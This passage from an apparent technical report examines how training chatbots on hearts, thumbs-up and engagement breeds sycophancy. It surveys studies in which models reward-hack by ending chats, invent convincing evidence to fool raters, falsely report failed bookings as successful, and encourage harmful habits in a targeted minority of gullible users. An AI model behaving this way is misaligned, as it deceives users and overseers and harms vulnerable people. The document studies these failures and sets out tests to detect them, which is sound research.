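| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% range is 19% to 37% for that increase and under 1% to 19% for the smaller one, so the lower weight may have had very little effect. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes every prompt is independent, when one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

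Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between such scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means a rater would prefer the original version's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. By that measure, the loss was modest. The higher weight did not produce more unsafe answers than the lower one, though both did slightly worse than the original.

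The main visible change in the replies was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship conversations, where they were already common.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, because people often give a heart when a pleasant conversation ends. The version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, sometimes with phrases like "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues treat this as reward hacking.

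Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. That could matter to the woman with the coffee plan, who might get encouragement without being asked whether she has any customers.

Han and colleagues did not measure whether users ended up better informed, whether the new versions endorsed more false beliefs, or whether users of those versions were more likely to return. The experiment is strong evidence that training on hearts produces more hearts and a warmer manner. The evidence that this training misleads people is only indirect and comes from the reward model, whose scores barely depended on accuracy.

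### How a small preference grows in training

Even a weight of 0.1 can change the chatbot a lot if β, the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, is small.

Imagine a chatbot with only two possible replies to a mistaken user, one that validates the mistake and one that corrects it. Training settles when the two replies have the same score after the drift penalty, because until then the chatbot can raise its average by giving the better-scoring reply more often. Setting the two penalised scores equal gives

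odds of validation after training = odds before × exp((s(validation) − s(correction)) / β)

Shapira and colleagues use the general version of this formula, which covers any number of replies.

Say raters prefer the validating reply 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a score difference of 0.20. If the starting model validates 20% of the time, its odds of doing so are 0.25. With β at 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. The new odds are 1.85, or a probability of 65%.

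| Strength of drift penalty, β | Validation before training | Validation after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 93% |

The raters are the same in every row, and barely more than half of them prefer validation. A chatbot that validates 93% of the time does not reflect their views in any ordinary sense, because training has pushed it toward the slightly higher-scoring answers as far as the penalty allows.

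Best-of-N sampling can have a similar effect. In the extreme case where every validating draft outscores every correction, a chatbot that validates the user in 20% of its drafts will do so in 59% of its replies if it picks the best of four drafts, and in 97% if it picks the best of sixteen.

The starting model also matters. If it validates only 1% of the time, the same raters and a β of 0.1 raise that to about 7%. A biased reward therefore leads to far fewer validating answers if the developer first teaches the model to correct false claims reliably.

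By the same formula, the effect is just as strong when raters prefer the correction. If 55% of them do, a β of 0.1 reduces validation from 20% to about 3%. Whether training makes a chatbot more sycophantic therefore depends on which reply the reward favours, and it often favours the truthful one.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong answer or an unjustified objection. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing replies had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of drafts increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on questions where the corrections scored higher.

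Counting which reply wins each comparison can also give the wrong idea of which behaviour the reward favours. Suppose validation beats correction 55% of the time in nine pairs of replies, but in a tenth pair the validation is so absurd that it wins only 5% of the time. When these win rates are converted to score differences, the nine pairs add up to +1.8 and the tenth contributes −2.9, so the average favours correction even though most raters preferred validation in nine of the ten pairs.

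### When several harmless signals add up

A developer may add several user signals to a reward that already works well. Suppose the main reward is 0.4 higher for correction than for validation, while each added signal is 0.15 higher for validation. The starting model again validates 20% of the time.

| Added signals | Net score difference | Validation after training, β = 0.1 | Validation after training, β = 0.05 |
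|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 for correction | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.25 for correction | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.10 for correction | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.05 for validation | 29% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.20 for validation | 65% | 93% |

With one or two added signals, training still makes validation rarer than it was in the starting model, but adding the third makes it more common. A team that tested each signal separately beside the main reward would find about 2% validation in each test and might reasonably approve all three. OpenAI has described something similar in its withdrawn GPT-4o update, where changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the sycophancy when combined.

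These calculations depend on four assumptions. The first is that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. The second is that training continues until it reaches the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, though real training may stop well short of that point. The third is that the rewards add together on the same prompts, whereas Meta used separate prompts for hearts, helpfulness and safety. The fourth is that each added signal brings independent pressure. If hearts and thumbs both reflect the same cheerful tone, a developer who adds thumbs may reduce the weight on hearts.

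Real chatbots also have far more than two possible replies. They could learn to correct people's mistakes warmly, which might still earn the heart. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a habit learned on one kind of prompt can spread to others.

Even so, the arithmetic helps in choosing a weight. The signal's effect depends on its weight multiplied by the difference in scores, so a weight of 0.3 means little until the developer knows how widely the signal's scores vary. A developer can collect questions in which the user is wrong, score a validating and a correcting reply to each, and compare the average differences.

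Suppose the main reward scores correction 0.4 higher than validation, and an unweighted heart model scores validation 0.5 higher than correction. If the heart model's weight is below 0.8, correction still has the higher total. To keep validation under 5%, with β at 0.1 and a starting rate of 20%, correction's total must be at least 0.16 higher, so the weight has to be below about (0.4 − 0.16) / 0.5, or 0.48. The developer should repeat the calculation with all the signals included, since each one reduces the same margin.

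### Flattery without any reward for agreement

A company might have a reason to build a flattering chatbot even if it removed every reward for agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, December 2026) presents a theoretical model in which sycophancy results from a company's wish to look reliable.

In this scenario, a user asks about something she already has an expectation about. The company has advertised its chatbot's accuracy on other tasks. She doesn't know whether the chatbot is equally accurate on her topic, and it is actually less accurate. The company decides in advance how the chatbot should turn its best estimate into an answer, aiming to keep her as confident as possible that the chatbot is as accurate as advertised.

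Suppose the woman with the coffee plan expects 60% of her subscribers to stay for a year, and the chatbot's best estimate is 50%. An answer of 55% would be sycophantic by the model's definition because it is closer to her expectation than the chatbot's estimate is, while an answer of 45% would be an exaggeration.

If she never checks, the company does best by exaggerating. A well-informed source relies mostly on its own evidence, so its answers often land far from what people expected. A weaker chatbot can imitate that boldness. In one example, the advertised source gives 97% of the weight to its own evidence and 3% to the user's expectation, while the actual chatbot gives its evidence only 30%. The best policy is then to stretch every departure from the user's expectation by

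√(0.97 / 0.30) ≈ 1.8

The chatbot would tell her 42%. If she checked a quarter of all answers at random, the stretch would fall to about 1.19 and the chatbot would say 48%. If she checked every answer, the stretch would still be about 1.06, because a small exaggeration makes the chatbot look better informed and adds little to the error that a check reveals.

People may instead accept an answer that matches their expectations and look up one that surprises them. A check tends to hurt the weaker chatbot, even an honest one, because its answers are further from the truth than those of the advertised source. It can avoid checks by giving unsurprising answers. In another example, Cheng and Reshidi let the chance of a check rise from zero for a fully expected answer to nearly 25% for a very surprising one. The best policy then moved about 85% of the chatbot's estimates towards the user's belief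 and exaggerated the rest.

The reason is easiest to see when the advertised source is nearly perfect. The company then chooses the answer with the lowest value of

chance of a check × (remaining uncertainty + (answer − best estimate)²)

Suppose the chatbot's remaining uncertainty has a variance of 100, so the truth is typically about 10 points from its estimate. Suppose also that the chance of a check is 10%, plus 1 percentage point for each point between the answer and what the woman expects. The honest answer of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.20 × 100, or 20. An answer of 53% has an expected penalty of 0.17 × 109, or about 18.5, which is close to the minimum. Telling her the 60% she expects has an expected penalty of 0.10 × 200, also 20. The company therefore does best by moving the answer slightly toward what she expects.

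The model also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. It is less common when the chatbot is nearly as accurate on a topic as advertised, because the chatbot then has little inaccuracy to hide. It is also less common when the chatbot knows almost nothing about the topic. Its honest estimates would then all be close to what the user already believed, which would reveal its ignorance, so it has to exaggerate. Sycophancy becomes more common as the advertised accuracy approaches perfection, provided that users check surprising answers more.

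Cheng and Reshidi's model is theoretical, and they did not test it on real chatbots. They assume that the user knows the company's reporting policy and updates her beliefs about the chatbot by the rules of probability, which few users could do. They also take her checking habits as given. But the company in their model wants to look reliable because users leave once they are convinced that it isn't. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise return visits could therefore create some of the same pressure, even without using hearts or thumbs up. Persuading users to check more wouldn't remove that pressure, because no pattern of checking in the model makes complete honesty the company's best policy.

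## Testing whether the trained model has learned to mislead its raters

A developer can use the signals and their weights to estimate which way training will push a chatbot, but still has to examine the trained model. One way is to ask the model questions with known answers before and after training. People judge its answers without seeing the answer key, and the developer compares how often they approve with how often the model is right. If approval has risen but correctness has not, training has probably made the model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

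Approval depends on three rates:

approval = correctness × share of right answers accepted + (1 − correctness) × false positive rate

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers are right, and raters accept 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. They then approve 48% + 12% = 60% of all answers. If training raises the false positive rate to 50% and changes nothing else, approval rises to 68%. A developer who looked only at approval would think the chatbot had improved.

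### Readers and programmers against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished three rewards. The true reward is whether an answer is correct. The human reward is whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct. The training reward, the only one the model trains on, is an automatic imitation of that person's verdict. They expected the weaknesses in human judgment to carry over into the training reward, so that a model trained to exploit them there would also fool people. Fooling people is harder than fooling a reward model, because text that a reward model scores highly can look absurd to a person.

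In the reading task, a small model, Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one trained on earlier human verdicts on such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, another small model, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, wrote programs that counted as correct if they passed every test in a set averaging 34 tests. The model was rewarded for passing just the two easiest, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests. This rough substitute for human judgment correlated 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

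The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it. For each task, the raters judged both versions' answers to 250 questions. They did not know which version wrote each answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
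|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three experiments. In programming, approval and the raters' error rate rose by almost the same amount. Accepting one more right answer raises approval and lowers the error rate, while accepting one more wrong answer raises both. If correctness had stayed exactly level, nearly all the extra approval would have gone to wrong programs. In the first reading experiment, errors rose much more than approval, which suggests that readers also rejected more right answers. They were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

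Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that both versions got wrong. Otherwise the trained model's errors might have been harder to spot simply because the questions were harder. This left about 100 questions per experiment, so an increase of 24 points is uncertain by roughly 13 points in either direction.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more errors with the trained model, so the result was not caused by a few careless raters. The raters also did not put in less effort, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

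The most useful check was to train the same models on the true reward. Correctness then improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed reward. This points to the flawed reward, rather than the training method, as the cause.

### How wrong answers became convincing

Both the original and the trained reading model invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's looked authoritative. To defend a wrong answer about open-access journals, the trained model produced precise figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies, and a rater cited them in agreeing with the answer. The trained model also selected real fragments of a passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

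After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were also more often consistent, with subtler errors about cause and effect. In one case, the original model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and the rater noticed.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read than the original model's, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow the code relied on running their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full test set, and the rater caught its mistake because the code was clear. The trained model's program passed 26.8%, but the rater accepted it. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious errors that programmers look for first.

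Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activity, without human raters. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

### What the reward model could not see

Wen and colleagues presented their experiment as a test of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the software had cut each passage to its first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, some 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. During reinforcement learning, neither reward model received any of the passage.

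If the model lacks the relevant part of the passage, it can only guess an answer and produce a persuasive argument for the guess, and a reward model without the passage has no basis for scoring that argument except how good it sounds. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The programming experiment had milder problems. The software cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the result.

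They then fixed the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed flat or fallen before. When they removed the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but correctness did not fall. The original decline therefore depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

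Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were wrong had become more convincing. Correctness and the false positive rate can rise together. Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three experiments, with limited computing resources.

Wen's team replied in the forum version of the criticism, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies also have to shorten their training texts. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper had mentioned neither choice. They also pointed out that in the earlier research Wen's team cited as a precedent, judges without the full passage at least had a tool to verify quotations.

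The human results still show that people accepted these particular models' wrong answers more often after training, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The reading experiment best fits cases where neither the chatbot nor the user has the facts. For example, the woman with the coffee plan might ask about food licences in her town when the chatbot has no information on the local rules and she has no time to look them up. The experiment is a poor guide to questions where the chatbot has the facts and the rater can check them.

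The raters' three-minute limit also matters. A 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they could only search it. Wen and colleagues did not test how more time or greater expertise among raters would change the result. Their models were also very small by the standards of 2026, and a stronger model might give correct answers more often or argue more convincingly for wrong ones.

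### Training on simulated users

Paid raters usually judge answers from a model that has no information about them. A chatbot trained on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often has such information, because users describe themselves and their problems in the conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training in that situation. Carroll is also one of Wen's critics, who accept that training on user feedback has made live systems mislead people.

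The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations served as thumbs up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs down. The chatbot trained on both, held new conversations, and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

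| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket or table | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Report false success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on whether to try something risky | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
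| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

In one therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about taking medicines from work to sell. The trained chatbot called this "a temporary loan". Three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when trained.

Users would probably not all reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Most had profiles describing them as independent, and rated sound advice higher. The rest were described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

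The chatbot could tell gullible users from others without seeing the word "gullible". In one follow-up experiment, the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to mislead users who liked red. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the later conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others.

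### How an average hides the people who were misled

If a chatbot starts encouraging a harmful habit in every conversation with the 2% of users who are gullible, but with no one else, the overall rate rises from 0% to only 2%. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from a gullible user (0.98^100). Standard benchmarks can also miss the problem, because their questions may give no sign that the user is gullible. When Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language, the model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original.

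The gullible 2% of users could also give more than 2% of the ratings, as with hearts from companionship conversations. The experiment did not include this effect.

Williams and colleagues found that extra safety training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which could falsely reassure a developer. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more, but no version of the filter worked reliably in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the chatbot from falsely reporting success, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

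Reading a model's reasoning might not help much in detecting whether it has learned to mislead its raters. When researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Williams and colleagues chose how their simulated users would react, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour. They acknowledge that some settings are unrealistic, since the booking system always failed and people who took the risky step went on to enjoy it. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users reacts this way. The Claude.ai ratings make that plausible, since users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs rated those conversations above the baseline.

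Simulated users differ from real ones even when nobody designs them to be gullible. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people across 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than real people did. Simulations can also underestimate or overestimate how often AI agents succeed with real users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents never succeeded with simulated users on the hardest tasks, but succeeded 31% of the time with real Americans. On a set of easier tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with real ones.

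Both comparisons involved practical tasks, so their results may not apply to conversations about addiction or politics. They are still a good reason to distrust any rate of harm measured with simulated users. The targeting result depends less on such rates. It shows that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of users whose feedback rewards harm, provided that something in the conversation distinguishes them.

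### Claims that no longer follow what the model knows

A model may mislead people because training has damaged its grasp of the facts, or because its claims no longer depend on them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations. They used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech without regard for its truth.

In the main test, an AI shopping assistant answered questions about a product feature, such as whether a phone supported 5G. The shopper could see only the price. In some cases the assistant had information that the product had the feature, in others that it did not, and in the rest it had no information either way. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the shopper that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

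| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations were equally common, the share of claims matching the assistant's information would have fallen from 71% to 44%. Meanwhile, the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The shopper learns that the phone lacks 5G only after the phone arrives, so a rating given in the shop cannot reflect this.

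To find out what the model treated as true, Liang and colleagues asked it separately in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between that probability and the model's claims|

An index near 0 means that the model's claims closely follow what it treats as true, or consistently reverse it, as a systematic liar's would. An index near 1 means that the claims are almost unrelated to what the model treats as true. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's multiple-choice answers did not get worse by a similar amount, so it seemed to have kept most of its information but stopped reporting it faithfully. The index does not show why, because a model that told every shopper "yes" would also score close to 1.

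Liang and colleagues estimated how each kind of misleading language affected the value people got from their purchases. After training, the most harmful kind was paltering, or saying things that are literally true but create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Its estimated harm had nearly doubled. Empty rhetoric also became more common, but it had no clear effect on what people bought. This is some reason to worry more about selective replies than vague ones, at least in shopping.

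Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, but by only 7.9% across a wider set of assistant roles and 4.1% on political questions. People barely agreed on which replies counted as any of these kinds. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the AI judge matched the majority 70–90% of the time. The shopping table is stronger evidence because it depends on whether a product had a feature, which is much less open to interpretation.

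### When persuasion is the goal

Newer experiments have mostly rewarded persuasion directly rather than repeating Wen's test on larger models. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model act as prosecutor in real criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court. Another model acted as juror and reported its belief in the defendant's guilt after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was essentially how far that belief rose. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could use another model to identify invented claims.

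With a sceptical juror, the two main prosecutor models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, invented about one claim per case at first and more than six after 100 training steps. They also invented more claims in two settings outside the training, house sales and nutrition advice. Both false information and logical argument were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion, so training could favour whichever worked and was easiest to find.

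Wei and colleagues then asked the prosecutor models whether their invented claims were true. During training, the inventions became more obvious, but the models became worse at recognising them. They made more mistakes when asked mid-trial than when they assessed the same claim outside the trial. Some of the false claims therefore looked like deception and others like confusion. Making the models better at detecting inventions did not reliably make them more honest. The remedy with the best balance combined guidance on honest strategies, examples of honest argument and a penalty for dishonest tactics.

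*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in models trained to compete for simulated audiences. The training raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. On social media, it raised engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These are relative increases, so the rise in disinformation could look large because the starting rate was very low.

Evidence from real people is less clear about the role of falsehood. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training for persuasion increased the models' persuasive effect by up to 51%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that such training may make models less truthful, but notes that the study does not show that inaccurate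 claims are more persuasive than accurate ones. Models may become less accurate because they run out of reliable facts as they make more claims.

These researchers asked for persuasion more explicitly than a developer does by training on thumbs-up ratings. Their results are most relevant where users reward convincing answers that they cannot check.

### Running the test

1. Collect questions from the topics the chatbot trained on, with answers that experts have settled without a time limit. Include some in which the user states a mistaken belief. Confirm that the chatbot and the reward model both received the material they needed during training.
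2. Have the starting version and the trained version answer the same questions. If possible, add a version trained only on correctness for comparison.
3. Show the answers to people with the same knowledge and time as the usual raters. Hide which version wrote each answer, and never give one person the same question twice.
4. Record each verdict and how confident the rater was. Repeat part of the test with more time and reference material, to see whether the errors persist.
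5. Compare correctness, approval and false positive rates. Calculate the false positive rates on questions that both versions got wrong.
6. Repeat the questions with different user profiles, including people who seem dependent or easily led, and report each group separately.

Raters should see answers in the same form as users do, because the form can change their verdicts. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this with an AI that was right half the time. Explanations supporting the AI's answer made people accept more wrong answers. A list of points for and against the answer led to the lowest false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

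The following invented results come from 1,000 questions about business rules, put to a starting version and three trained ones.

| Result | Starting version | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 700 | 600 | 700 |
| Right answers accepted | 480 (80%) | 560 (80%) | 510 (85%) | 630 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 400 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
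| Approval | 60% | 65% | 71% | 78% |
| False trust | 20% | 14% | 28% | 19% |

Version A has improved honestly, but has the lowest approval of the three trained versions. Version B is no more accurate than the starting version and has become better at getting wrong answers accepted. Version C is harder to judge because it is more accurate and its false trust is slightly lower than at the start, but raters are now much more likely to accept each wrong answer. In total, people accept 150 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones, which might be a good trade for questions about opening hours but not for questions about tax.

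Version C's 300 remaining errors may be on the hardest questions, so the developer should compare the two versions on the questions both got wrong before concluding that C has become more persuasive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 40%, the developer also needs about 360 wrong answers from each version. A model that is right 90% of the time would have to answer 3,600 questions to produce that many.

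Some questions, such as whether the coffee plan is sound, have no answer key. The developer can still test the checkable claims in the chatbot's reply, such as whether the woman needs a food licence or how much tax she will owe.

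## Testing a new version on live users and deciding whether to release it

Once a chatbot has passed its offline tests, its developer usually tries it on real users in an A/B test. The test gives strong evidence about whatever the developer measures. However, developers mostly measure how much people use the chatbot and how well they like its answers, and a misleading chatbot can do well on both.

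Meta and OpenAI have each described tests on live users in detail. Meta wanted to make its social chatbots more engaging and largely succeeded. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o after a favourable test and withdrew it within days.

### How Meta measured engagement

For each new version of its artificial characters, Meta typically assigned 10% of traffic to the new model and another 10% to the current one, then compared the two groups over seven days. Nie and colleagues define two engagement metrics. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people take part, and its average includes people who never used the chatbot that week:

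breadth = average over all users of (days with any engagement / days in the test)

Engagement depth measures how much people do once they take part, for example how many messages they send:

depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all

Meta reports the change in each as a lift:

lift = 100 × (new version's average / current version's average − 1)

If people with the current version engage on 20% of days, a breadth lift of 8.8% means people with the new version engage on about 21.8%.

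Depth can mislead because it leaves out everyone who sent nothing. Suppose 100 people in each group would normally use the chatbot, half of them sending 10 messages a week and half sending 50, for an average of 30. The new version's opening message then puts off 30 of the light users, who send nothing. The remaining 70 people average about 39 messages, so depth rises by 29% even though nobody sent more and the total fell from 3,000 messages to 2,700. Breadth would fall, so it helps to read the two measures together.

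### Eight versions on live users

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight more versions this way. Before each test, it also calculated separate win rates for prompts from real users and from internal testers. A win rate is how often Meta's reward model preferred the new version's reply over the previous version's for the same prompt.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
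|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Versions 11 and 14 were clear successes. Version 14 raised breadth by 6.5% and depth by 7.4% even at the low end of each 95% range. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both metrics, but their own figures show only six, since version 8 slightly lowered breadth and version 12 lowered depth. Versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 improved both by more than chance would easily explain.

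If every gain had lasted, the eight versions together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. A seven-day test is too short to show whether gains last. People may talk more to a character whose manner has changed for a week and then lose interest, or they may form a habit that only shows up later. Nie and colleagues report that engagement did keep growing over the period, but caution that the models did not cause all of the growth.

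A rise in engagement also doesn't show that the conversation got better. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and in a separate test that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole version did. In version 10, the chatbot began sending pictures without being asked, and the researchers say this was the main reason for that version's gain.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 should have been the best version according to the reward model, which rated its replies to user prompts above the old version's 70.7% of the time. On internal prompts, the figure was only 43.7%, so the old version did better there. When version 12 was tested on live users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%, with a 95% range from −5.6% to −0.2%.

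Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They say reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of reply that the reward model could not score reliably, so its high scores for those replies meant little. They also say version 12 used emojis aggressively, although their results table shows emojis in 16.7% of its replies, a smaller share than in version 10.

Meta responded by aiming to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, which is a sensible defence against reward hacking. The team also now treats a large gap between results on user prompts and internal prompts as a warning.

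There is little evidence for a limit of 65% in particular. Three versions scored above it on user prompts, and two of them, 11 and 14, were among the most successful. Version 14 came after Meta had adopted the limit, and strict enforcement would have kept it from users. Nie and colleagues nevertheless count version 14 as within the limit, perhaps because it scored 64.0% on a second reward model, which compared two replies side by side. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the limit as 70%.

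The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the failed version more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But it's easy to find a rule that fits a single failure, and Meta would need several more failures to know whether this rule works.

Version 12 failed on engagement, and these safeguards protect against a reward model that wrongly estimates engagement. They would not stop a version that kept people talking by telling them what they wanted to hear, because its win rates could agree with each other and its breadth and depth could both rise.

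### Why Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning

Meta modeled two user signals, a thumbs up and a further message from the user. In a small study, the scores from these models rose over successive versions of the chatbot and largely agreed with the main reward model. Nie and colleagues still decided against rewarding the chatbot directly for these scores because they had found four biases that it could exploit.

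People often left a clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs up to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on those ratings favored long answers over clarifying questions. Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions also asked fewer follow-up questions.

Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when they and the chatbot exchanged thanks and good wishes. As a result, the signal model came to favour flattery, much as the chatbot trained on hearts learned to say goodbye. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy problem in ChatGPT.

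The other two biases made the signal models worse at measuring the quality of a reply. The ratio of positive to negative signals varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and making pictures, so a model could predict signals well by recognising the type of conversation. And if the user had seemed happy in earlier turns, the model tended to predict a good reaction whatever the latest reply was like. A developer who saw such a model predict reactions accurately could easily overestimate how well it measured the quality of answers.

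After version 12 failed, Meta used the signal models only as extra scores when ranking drafts for rejection sampling. This limits the damage because ranking can only choose among replies the chatbot already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can keep making a rewarded habit more common. The bias remains, though, and a chatbot retrained for each version on slightly flattering top-ranked replies could still become more flattering over time.

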